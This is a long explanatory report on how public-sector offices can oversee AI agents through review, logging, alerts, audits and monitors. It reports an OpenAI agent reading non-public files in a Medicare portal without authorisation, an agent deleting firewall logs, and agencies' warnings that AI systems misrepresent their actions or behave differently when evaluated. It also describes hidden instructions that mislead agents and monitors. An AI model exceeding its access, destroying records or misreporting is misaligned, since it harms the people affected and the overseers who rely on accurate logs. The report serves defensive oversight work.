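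*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 per cent in the latest tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent. In the same projects, approval of code written by people did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

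The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and his colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. They favour habituation, a gradual loss of attention through repetition, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. This is some evidence for habituation, but reviewers who find fewer faults will also write fewer comments. Even at the end, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions.

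Experience can also change how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with the company's products. New users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something seems unusual. The benefits office can't rely on the same habit for suspensions, because a claimant whose payment has stopped has already lost something, whereas a programmer who steps in late can often undo a bad edit.

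### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks the problem is more fundamental than inattentive reviewers. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, others emphasise officials' freedom to depart from the computer's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". All assume that people can supervise algorithms effectively, but Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts this.

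He cites police in London who thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges did depart from algorithmic advice, but often to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. He also doubts the usual remedies. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

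Green's second step is that the rules may lead an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, because having a human reviewer makes the algorithm seem acceptable. When the algorithm harms someone, the blame falls on the frontline official who approved its output, although senior managers chose the system and set her workload. The FedScoop opinion article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* makes a similar point about reviewers who lack the information, expertise, time or support to challenge a system.

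One reply is that some reviewers do catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. The staff overrode many of the scores that were wrong. Green acknowledges this result but considers it an exception.

Another reply is that much of his evidence concerns predictions. A judge has no firm basis for overruling a risk score because she can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, but an official approving a rent change can check the tenancy agreement for the right answer. This difference suggests that review should work better for checkable facts than for forecasts. However, it only helps if the official looks, and Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands that were shown on the screen.

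Whether a weak reviewer is better than none depends largely on what the agency would do if it knew how little its reviewers catch. Suppose the agent would wrongly suspend 21 payments a year and officials catch three. If the office would have used the agent anyway, three families are better off because of the review. But if managers approved the agent only because an official would check its work, review has contributed to the other 18 wrongful suspensions.

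Psychologists also ask, in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, how doctors who are right in 80 per cent of cases would know when to overrule a diagnostic system that is right in 90 per cent. They conclude that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate. This counts against asking officials to second-guess a system that is better than they are at the same task. The argument is weaker when the reviewer has information the system lacks, such as what the claimant said in a phone call.

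Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval. He does not want governments to ban algorithms outright or let them decide alone. The process would be slow, and for a new kind of agent the evidence often won't exist yet. The benefits office could produce some itself by testing its officials on old cases with known answers before deploying the agent.

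### The staffing sum

Careful review also has to be affordable. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's 500,000 inspections a year give an idea of the scale. If a person spent three minutes approving one agent action for each inspection, the work would take:

500,000 × 3 ÷ 60 = 25,000 hours a year

At about 1,650 working hours per person, that is about 15 full-time posts. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each check takes three minutes. The agency would need about 50 posts at ten minutes per check, and fewer than three at 33 seconds, which is roughly how long Hossain's volunteers took with the best screen. If each inspection involved five separate three-minute approvals, the agency would need about 76 posts.

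Fifteen staff posts may be manageable for a national agency, so the volume alone doesn't make review impossible. But agencies with agents are also tempted to do more. Checking each of the industry's roughly seven million drivers for three minutes once a year would take about 212 people.

In the benefits office, reviewing the agent's 2,000 weekly requests for documents would take 100 hours at three minutes each. A specialist could spend half an hour on each of the 40 proposed suspensions and finish in 20 hours, a fifth of the time.

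### The dispute among US officials

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 that he thought keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to his department's staff and contractors, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. He wants agents to do the work and report back.

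Rojas attaches conditions to this. The agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. The agency needs a good risk management framework, an analysis of its networks, a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world, and continuous monitoring. So in his view, monitoring and permission limits can replace review, at least where the agency has built them properly.

Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), disagreed at the same event. MeriTalk (2026) quotes him as saying that the "human has always to be in the loop". FedScoop reports that he compared using AI agents to giving a gun to a child, where the adult remains responsible for the consequences. His argument is about responsibility, so it doesn't depend on how many errors the reviewer catches. Green would answer that it makes little sense to hold officials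 responsible for errors they can't realistically find.

Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several units of the Department of Transportation (DOT), wants AI agents to make some decisions without a person involved. Otherwise, he told another conference, "your human will always be your limiting factor", FedScoop reported. His agency suspects that many fraudulent haulage companies escape inspection. For those companies, an unsupervised agent only has to be better than no check at all, which is a much lower standard than the work of a careful official. Saini would start with "benign decisions", such as asking a company for documents.

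The three officials may disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. An agent could ask a haulage company for paperwork without approval, while an official still decides whether to take away the company's licence. They would still have to agree on which tasks are benign. In the benefits office, a request for documents can start a deadline and lead to a lost payment, so Saini's own example might not count as benign there. Neither Rojas nor Phogat gave figures on how many errors their reviewers catch, which one would need to choose between their positions.

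### Signs that review is failing

An approval rate near 100 per cent is the most visible warning sign, but it becomes informative only next to an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. Officials can't catch more errors than the number of requests they refuse or correct, so:

highest possible catch rate = share of requests refused or corrected ÷ share of requests that are wrong

If later checks show that 3 per cent of the agent's proposals were wrong and officials refused or corrected only 1 per cent, the officials caught at most a third of the errors. The share is lower if some of the proposals they refused were correct.

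Setting a quota for refusals would be a mistake. An official with a quota to fill may refuse good proposals, and Green points out that it is awkward to require people to disagree regularly with a system that the agency adopted for its accuracy. Managers can be led to set a quota by guidance suggesting that officials who almost always agree with a system aren't really deciding.

Very short times per case are a second sign. The system has to measure how long an official has the case open, because the time between the agent's request and the official's answer is mostly waiting time. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median gap between submission and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell. They think this reflects a longer queue and less active reading.

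Reviewers' written comments are of limited use for detecting declining effort. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), tested whether reviewers' language would show this decline before their approval rates changed. But the comments were short from the start, with a median of 11 words, and reviewers' styles varied so much that no single feature of the wording could track effort in all of them. An office that requires officials to type a reason for each approval will probably get many perfunctory entries such as "checked, fine".

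The most direct test is to plant errors. The office takes old cases with known answers, changes a rent or a date in each, and mixes them in with the day's work. Approving a planted case must have no effect, just as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment never ran. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that officials catch.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors officials catch. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 56 to 94 per cent. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real mistakes, because officials may always spot a rent of 6,500 entered instead of 650 but miss a plausible 690. The test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so the office also needs to recheck a sample of approved cases.

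### Remedies and their effects

The best-supported remedy is to give reviewers better information. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, most of the improvement came from showing the exact details, the instructions and the full log. Linking the same facts into one statement raised the catch rate by another 8.3 percentage points, but with only 20 people per screen, this gain could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the researchers estimated a gain of 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. They did not register their analysis in advance and call the results exploratory.

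A linked statement is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. The monitor that Hossain's team built detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations in a separate test. A reviewer who relied on it would get no warning about the rest, and might look less carefully because the screen usually shows her what matters.

Asking for approval less often, and about larger decisions, also looks promising. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents but only 3 per cent of its requests for individual permissions. Users may reject many plans because they want something different rather than because they found a danger, but they are evidently reading them. This gives some support to GOV.UK's idea of having the user deliberately confirm a whole plan once. For the benefits agent, an official could approve the new rent, the new award and the letter to the claimant together,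 as long as the agent has to ask again if any of them changes.

Standing rules can remove routine requests from the approval queue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines whether people without a software background can write such rules in plain language. It cites an analysis of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they can't inspect. They also warn that a rule set in advance may not fit a later situation. A rule that lets an agent correct spelling in addresses without asking could also let it change a street name to that of another real street.

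The remaining requests can require different amounts of effort from the reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when an action is hard to undo. This makes sense, but officials will soon ignore strong warnings if they appear on every request.

An automated check can screen each request before a person sees it. In Anthropic's experiment, its check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so human review added very little. The only evidence for this comparison is Anthropic's own data, and a check that detects destructive computer commands would not necessarily detect an unlawful suspension. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

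There is less evidence for changing how reviewers work. Yu and his co-authors suggest, but did not test, rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals by one person, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later. Research that De-Arteaga and her colleagues cite found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance on a computer's advice, and that automation bias decreases when people expect to have to justify their decisions to others. Smaller workloads and occasional discussions of individual cases are therefore reasonable to try, but an office would need to be careful that accountability doesn't turn into the blame-shifting Green describes.

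The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and they worried that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving overseers data on their own performance and biases, having them justify overrides, and monitoring the results of decisions that people and AI make together. In the benefits office, an official who approves a wrongful suspension might never find out at present. With this feedback, the official would hear about it when the claimant won her appeal.

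## Recording and watching what the agent does

Many of the benefits agent's actions take effect without anyone's approval, and officials will miss some errors in the actions they do review. Without later checks, the office learns of a mistake only when a claimant complains or wins an appeal, which may take months. Monitoring should let the office find mistakes sooner.

Staff can use monitoring to stop an action in progress if a warning reaches them within seconds or minutes. They can also use it to find an error within hours or days and correct it before it does much harm, or to reconstruct what happened years later for an appeal or an audit.

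Monitoring can stop an action only if there is a delay before it takes effect. When an action takes effect instantly, as sending an email does, monitoring can only prevent later ones. But if the office prints its letters at 5 pm, a warning at 3 pm can still stop a wrong letter from being posted. Payments that go to the bank in an overnight batch allow a similar delay. The office can create more of these delays by having its systems hold the agent's letters for a few hours, though this makes the service slightly slower.

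### What to record

All three uses depend on the log. The Government of Canada wants it to cover the tools an agent used, the actions it took, the approvals people gave, and the key inputs and outputs, in a form that investigators can easily understand. The six cybersecurity agencies, in guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate, also recommend logging what information the agent retrieved and every change to its identity or permissions.

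The table shows what one record could look like when the benefits agent corrects a rent from 600 to 650.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 118,204 (the next record must be 118,205) |
| Time | 18 November 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Agent | Changes agent 2, model version 5, policy version 14 |
| Acting for | Staff member 3071 |
| Task and case | Change of circumstances, case 4417 |
| Documents opened | Letter, tenancy agreement (page 2) |
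| Enclosures not opened | None |
| Tool | "Correct rent", version 3 |
| Types of value passed | Case number, amount, date |
| Authority check | Allowed, within the cap |
| Outcome | Version 7 of the housing record replaced version 6 |
| Approval | Not required for this entry; the new award awaits an official |

The record leaves out the rents, as the Canadian guide prefers, but an auditor can use the version numbers to find them in the benefits system. The row for unopened enclosures helps with appeals, because a claimant may want to know what the agent did not open as well as what it used.

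If the agent had misread the new rent as 690, the record would look the same, because 690 is also within the cap. An auditor would find the error only by opening page 2 of the agreement and comparing it with version 7 of the record. If a log doesn't link to the evidence, auditors can use it to confirm that an agent kept to its permissions, but not that it got the case right.

The software has to record each step the agent takes as it happens, along with the versions of the model and the policy in use at the time. Staff can't fill gaps in the log later by running the agent again, because it may act differently the second time.

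Reconstructing what happened is harder when several agents share a task. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a group of agents makes an error while approving payments or updating records. Nobody can tell which agent caused it because each logged only part of what happened. If the benefits office has one agent read letters and another update records, both should use the same case and task numbers, and a single log should hold the messages between them.

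### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log can destroy the evidence of a mistake without intending to hide it. In the earlier example, the agent deleted firewall logs because it had been asked to tidy up. An attacker who controls an agent has a motive to delete records, and the six agencies also warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their own actions.

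The ordinary software around the model should therefore create each record and send it to a separate system. The agent's account needs no access to that system. The six agencies recommend running agents in isolated areas without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete log or audit records until a person approves it. Numbering the records consecutively makes a deletion easy to spot.

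The office can also have a program compare the log every night with the benefits system's own history of changes. If the benefits system shows 212 changes by the agent and the log shows 209, someone needs to find the three missing from the log. The six agencies similarly advise using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

A protected log can still be incomplete. Tools may operate outside what the office monitors, as the agencies note, and an older system may close a case by itself after an update. Even a complete log can be misleading. In the agencies' purchasing example, normal-looking records delayed the discovery of the attack.

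### How much happens before anyone notices

Detection delay is the time between a wrong action and someone noticing it. Suppose the benefits agent carries out 200 actions an hour, each in a different case, and a faulty update to its instructions takes six hours to come to light:

200 actions an hour × 6 hours = 1,200 cases

The fault could have affected any of these 1,200 cases. If it affects one case in 200, about six claimants have a wrong result, and if it affects every case, all 1,200 do. Staff can't tell at first which cases are wrong, so they have to check them all, which takes 60 hours at three minutes each.

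An agent that handles 200 cases an hour overnight completes 2,800 between 6 pm and 8 am, before anyone arrives to read an alert. If no one is on duty at night, the office could run the agent only during the day or limit its night work to drafts.

### The Medicare portal intrusion

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long a government can take to learn what an AI agent has done in its systems. An agent that the American company OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a portal with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read non-public files. No Australian agency had deployed the agent.

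Most of the dates come from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged these messages into a timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
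| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement reaches the Australian public | 97 |

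Some reports date the intrusion to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

OpenAI found the intrusion, which Services Australia had not noticed, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It could do this only because it had kept records of the runs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

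The company then waited about four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned to notify people even with partial information. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public and was unread for 35 and a half hours, until staff did their daily check of the inbox. An agent taking 200 actions an hour would complete 7,100 in that time. Services Australia has a security centre that operates day and night, but that doesn't help until someone reads the warning.

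The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence that it accessed patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese also called the incident minor in terms of privacy. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

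Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review and accepted them all, but it did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public therefore still has no explanation of why Services Australia missed the intrusion. An earlier audit had found the agency's arrangements for managing cybersecurity incidents only "partly effective" (Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*), but nothing published so far connects those weaknesses with this case.

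Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. Under the written recommendations, however, the government would only "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit. Another recommendation is to explore legal protection for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

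OpenAI says it now alerts governments faster. Kwon told the inquiry in October that the company monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use, and that this had allowed it to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). This is the company's own account of a single incident, but 48 hours is much faster than 83 days.

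The benefits office's log covers only the office's own agents, so it would not have recorded an intrusion like this. The office needs ordinary security monitoring to detect agents run by other people. But the delays after OpenAI's discovery could happen with any agent. A caseworker who notices a strange letter may want to be sure before she reports it, and her report may then wait in a shared mailbox. The office should tell staff to report suspicions early and have the reports sent to a named person with a deputy.

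### Alert rules

An alert rule specifies what the monitoring software looks for and whom it contacts. The six agencies recommend either fixed rules or a comparison with the agent's normal behaviour, and say unusual patterns should trigger an alert or a pause. The benefits office might start with these rules, whose numbers are invented.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a forbidden tool or a case it isn't working on | The system pauses the agent and calls the security officer |
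| A case changes status after one of the agent's updates | The system pauses the agent, and a caseworker checks the case |
| The log and the benefits system's own history disagree | The system pauses the agent and calls the security officer |
| The share of applications the agent marks as incomplete rises from 20 to 30 per cent in a day | A caseworker checks 20 of them the same day |
| Officials refuse or correct five similar proposals in a day | The agent's owner looks for a common cause |
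| Ten claimants in a day say they have already sent a document the agent requested | The office holds the remaining letters while the owner investigates |

For the signals in the first three rows, the software pauses the agent before a person has looked, using a switch outside the agent. These signals should be rare, so an occasional unnecessary pause does little harm. A person should check the other signals first, because they can have innocent explanations. For example, applications might be incomplete more often because the office has just changed its form.

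The last two rows use information the office already has but may not connect with the agent. The six agencies would prioritize reviewing cases in which a person refused an action or a safeguard blocked it. Complaints are useful because claimants know things the log doesn't contain. However, a lack of complaints proves little, because people who comply with a wrong request never call.

Comparing an agent with its own past behaviour has a serious weakness, because a mistake it has made since its first day looks normal. If the agent has always misjudged claimants with irregular hours, the pattern never changes and no alert appears. The six agencies describe a related problem, in which detection tools that have learned normal behaviour may miss an attacker using a stolen identity until something plainly abnormal happens.

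### Automated monitors

A second AI model can also read the log and flag actions that look wrong. The six agencies suggest having another agent check new tasks against the organisation's policy. They also suggest comparing what an agent said it would do with what it did. They give no figures for how well these checks work.

Anthropic's automated check and the monitor built by Hossain's team, both described earlier, each missed about one harmful action in nine. Neither had to judge whether a benefits decision was correct, which requires knowing the rules and the evidence.

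The number of false alarms largely determines whether staff can use a monitor. At 200 actions an hour, the benefits agent carries out 8,000 in a 40-hour week. If 0.5 per cent of these are wrong, a monitor that detects 89 per cent of errors finds about 36 of the 40. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions that it flags.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms a week | All alerts a week | Share of alerts that are real errors |
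|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 76 | 47% |
| 1% | 80 | 116 | 31% |
| 5% | 398 | 434 | 8% |

Even with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, only about one alert in twelve is real. Checking the alerts at three minutes each takes nearly 22 hours a week. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong will probably start to dismiss alerts quickly, like the people who approved one permission prompt after another. An office should measure false alarms on its own cases before it relies on a monitor, and ask any supplier that advertises a catch rate for the false-alarm rate as well.

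A monitor can also fail together with the agent. If both use the same AI model, they may misread the same date. A hidden instruction in a letter can also mislead both if they both read it. A simple program that compares each new rent with typical rents in the area is less capable, but the hidden instruction can't mislead it because it doesn't read the letter. The six agencies recommend overlapping safeguards for this reason. They also recommend regularly testing whether agents can get past the monitors.

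### Random audits

Alerts and monitors lead staff to the kinds of error that someone expected. To find other kinds, staff need to check randomly chosen cases that nothing has flagged. The Canadian guide recommends occasional spot checks, because an agent's work can become less accurate as data, tools or settings change. It also suggests having human experts do some of the agent's tasks by hand and comparing the results. The comparison is fairest if the experts don't see the agent's answers first. If the results differ, the agent or the experts may need retraining.

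The size of the sample depends on how rare the errors are. If 0.5 per cent of cases are wrong, each randomly chosen case has a 99.5 per cent chance of being correct. The chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 600 is:

1 − 0.995^600 = about 95 per cent

If the agent got 0.5 per cent of cases wrong, a random sample of 100 would have only a 39 per cent chance of including an error. Even if auditors check 600 cases and find no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5 per cent, which would mean 40 wrong cases a week for this agent. Checking 600 cases at three minutes each takes 30 hours, but cases that need a proper look at the evidence will take longer.

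The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they miss one in five, the office needs about 750 cases for the same 95 per cent chance. The calculation also assumes a random sample. If staff pick the cases that are easiest to find, or leave out those under appeal, they may never see the agent's worst work.

Errors often concentrate in one group, and an office that suspects which group can find them by auditing far fewer cases. Suppose 2 per cent of claimants have irregular hours, and the agent gets a quarter of their cases wrong but makes no other errors. The overall error rate is then 0.5 per cent, and a random audit would need about 600 cases to have the same chance of finding an error as an audit of 11 claimants with irregular hours. It makes sense to use both a random sample, to find unexpected errors, and small targeted samples of groups likely to have trouble.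 The Canadian guide also calls for checking whether outcomes differ between groups.

Audits are usually slower than alerts. If the office checks 120 cases a week, it needs five weeks to check 600. By then, at an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the agent will have made about 200 errors. Audits can measure how often the agent is wrong and reveal faults that nobody suspected, but they are a poor way to stop a sudden failure.

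### The agent's reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they act. This text, often called a chain of thought, appears to record why an agent did something. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its agentic AI addendum to the government's technical standard, recommends capturing this text and prompting models to "think step-by-step" so that they produce it. The six agencies also include internal reasoning among the things to monitor.

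Reasoning text can show problems that don't appear in a list of tool calls. Suppose the benefits agent marks a document as verified. The log shows an ordinary action, but the agent might have written in its reasoning that the attachment said to mark it as verified. Staff who read this would know at once that a hidden instruction had worked.

However, the text is another output of the model and may not match what determined the action. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and may give false information about their intentions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. If other new models develop the same way, an upgrade could make this record much less useful, even though the office would still collect just as much text.

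Staff should therefore treat reasoning text as a lead. If it includes a rent of 690 from the tenancy agreement, an auditor can open the agreement and check. The absence of anything suspicious in the text isn't evidence that nothing suspicious happened. The office should not defend a decision on appeal by presenting the model's reasoning, because the claimant needs to know which facts and rules justify the result, and an official has to be able to confirm them.

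Reasoning text also tends to repeat personal details from the case. The Digital Transformation Agency says explanations must not expose personal or sensitive data, and suggests an auditable decision record where the reasoning might reveal such data. For the change of rent, this record could list the document, the page, the housing rule and the result. It would be shorter and easier to check than the reasoning, but it wouldn't show that a hidden instruction had influenced the agent. The office could keep the full reasoning for a limited time with restricted access, and put only the decision record in the claimant's file.

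### Why one-off approvals don't become continuous oversight

People have to check logs, alerts and audits routinely, and many public bodies have no unit assigned to do this. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipality about how their organisations oversee digital projects.

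The officials described oversight as a series of approvals. A project team consults the data protection or cybersecurity unit when it starts a project, uses a new kind of data, adds a feature or moves from a trial to wider use. The unit can veto the project, but once it approves, it is generally not involved again until the next such event. Only one of the six officials knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI specifically, and established oversight generally existed only where the law required it.

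Relations between the two sides made this worse. Interviewees often described the approval process as adversarial, and some said they had reduced a project's scope before showing it to the reviewing units. A team that has spent months getting approval has little reason to go back with a small doubt about how the system behaves. Staff also had high workloads, so they saw supervising imperfect digital tools as another burden.

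Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents make this arrangement unworkable because they produce so many events. The benefits agent carries out 1,600 actions in an eight-hour day, and a data protection officer who spent ten minutes on each could deal with only 48. The researchers conclude that the departments using an agent must do much of the daily oversight themselves, with some central coordination. They acknowledge the risk that the agent may influence the judgement of the staff who are supposed to supervise it.

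Schmitz and his co-authors also want monitoring tools to suit the people who use them. Existing tools often mix technical measurements with questions about the subject matter. In the benefits office, a technical team could watch refused requests, failed tool calls and changes in permissions, while caseworkers see the letter, the agreement and the figure the agent entered. They add that designers shouldn't assume they can observe a whole process, because older systems and paper files leave gaps that people have to fill.

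Six interviews are weak evidence, and all six officials came from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, so they probably know more about AI than most of their colleagues. They described the oversight of existing digital projects, from which the researchers inferred their conclusions about agents. But the pattern is plausible, and an office can easily check for it by asking who looked at the agent's log last week. Interviewees who had worked in teams that included both project staff and reviewers reported more success, which suggests giving the data protection officer a regular place in the team that runs the agent.

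### Privacy and the volume of records

A detailed log can become a second copy of every claimant's file. It may contain addresses, illnesses and family disputes, and people without access to the benefits system may be able to read it. The six agencies warn that agentic systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, internal data and access keys in one place. The log should therefore never contain a working token, and the office should record who reads the log.

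Advice differs on how much to keep. The six agencies want comprehensive records that include prompts, memory and reasoning. The Digital Transformation Agency wants agencies to capture the prompts that agents create and the inputs and outputs throughout a workflow, where record-keeping requires them. The Canadian guide is more sparing about recording the values themselves. The six agencies also acknowledge that logging everything can produce huge, repetitive and badly structured records, which makes the important entries hard to find.

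Reading the records usually costs more than storing them. At 8,000 actions a week, the benefits agent produces 416,000 records a year. Spending one minute on each would take about 6,900 hours, the work of slightly more than four full-time officials. OpenAI's search for incidents like the Medicare intrusion is an extreme case. According to Information Age, the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of data with AI models running on about 7,000 specialised processors.

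One compromise is to keep the short record in the table above for every action and a full record for only some. The full record includes the prompts, the text of the documents and the reasoning. It is kept for actions with severe consequences, cases that triggered an alert and a random sample of the rest. Fewer people can read the full records, and the office deletes them sooner. The drawback is that if an error comes to light in a case with only a short record, staff will know what the agent did but may never find out why.

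An office needs to keep the short records for at least as long as a claimant can appeal, and longer if a court case is under way. If it deleted its agent's log too early, it would be unable to show what had happened, like the Robodebt victims who no longer had their payslips.

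## Choosing the safeguards for each level of severity

Once an office has rated its agent's actions and checked the law, it has to decide which safeguards each action needs. Several governments have published conflicting guidance on this, and applying the strictest version to every action can cost far more than the errors would.

### What the official rules require

The Government of Canada treats approval as the default for state-changing actions, with the narrow exception described earlier. Departments must also monitor each agent and should plan how to staff the oversight and manage reviewer fatigue.

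The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For riskier actions, however, they recommend that several agents approve those with moderate stakes and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum to the Australian government's technical standard requires agencies to have a person in the loop or on the loop, so later audits alone would apparently not be enough.

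Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for any organisation that deploys agents. The framework suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and behaviour that is unusual for the agent, such as opening a database outside the scope of its work.

Digital NSW leaves the choice of safeguards to the agent's owner. It describes approval checkpoints as "optional" for autonomous agents but recommends starting pilots with a person in the loop.

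The last column of the table shows how each set of rules applies to the same action, a standard letter from the benefits agent asking a claimant for a document.

| Rules | Force | When a person approves | The letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Guidance for federal departments | Before any state-changing action, unless impact is low and undoing it is trivial | Needs approval unless the office can show that the exception applies |
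| Six agencies | Guidance for organisations in general | Before high-stakes actions; several agents approve moderate ones | Falls outside the recommended uses if the file is sensitive; otherwise several agents might approve it |
| Australia | A "must" for federal agencies | Either before actions or by intervening during them | A caseworker may supervise instead of approving |
| Singapore | Advice for organisations in general | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Needs approval, because sending communications is an example of an irreversible action |
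| New South Wales | Optional guidance | When the agent's owner requires it | The owner decides |

A Canadian office has to justify leaving a person out of the process, while in New South Wales the system's owner decides whether to include one. Australian federal agencies can also choose, but separate guidance from the Digital Transformation Agency lists mass notifications among the actions that need approval in advance. An agency that sends thousands of standard letters a month can't be sure whether it has a choice or needs approval first.

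Singapore's advice is hard to apply to an agent that writes to the public all day. IMDA considers continuous oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and having a person approve every communication would come close to that. The actions IMDA lists for approval are examples, so an office could reasonably limit approval to letters with serious consequences.

The six agencies seem to contradict themselves by recommending controls for uses they advise against. This may be partly because they address the controls mainly to developers and vendors, who can't know how their customers will use an agent. Read literally, however, their advice rules out the benefits agent, because claimants' files are sensitive. Their idea of having other agents approve an action is also hard to reconcile with Digital NSW's warning that agents can copy one another's mistakes.

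Changing the action sometimes resolves the conflict. If the office holds its letters for a few hours and has an official check each file before a claim closes, it has a reasonable case for using Canada's exception.

### The authority ladder

In a September 2026 FedScoop opinion article, *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes three levels of authority for AI in US federal agencies.

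1. Advisory AI reads approved information and proposes outputs, and a person acts on them. Ordinary privacy, accuracy and review controls are enough.
2. Bounded agents take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment. They get short-lived credentials, minimal access and full logging, and they need approval before they enter higher-impact systems.
3. Consequential agents run code in live systems, write to outsiders without review, alter important records or make decisions with legal or financial effects. Before allowing this, the agency needs an independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, a fast way to revoke credentials and tested plans for incidents.

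The ladder's top level is so broad that it would include both an agent that sends a standard letter without review and one that suspends payments. Tsipursky would also let an agent make consequential decisions once the agency has evaluated and isolated it, whereas under the Canadian guide a person would still confirm each one. He offers no evidence that agencies using such a ladder have fewer incidents, and he earns his living by helping organisations adopt AI.

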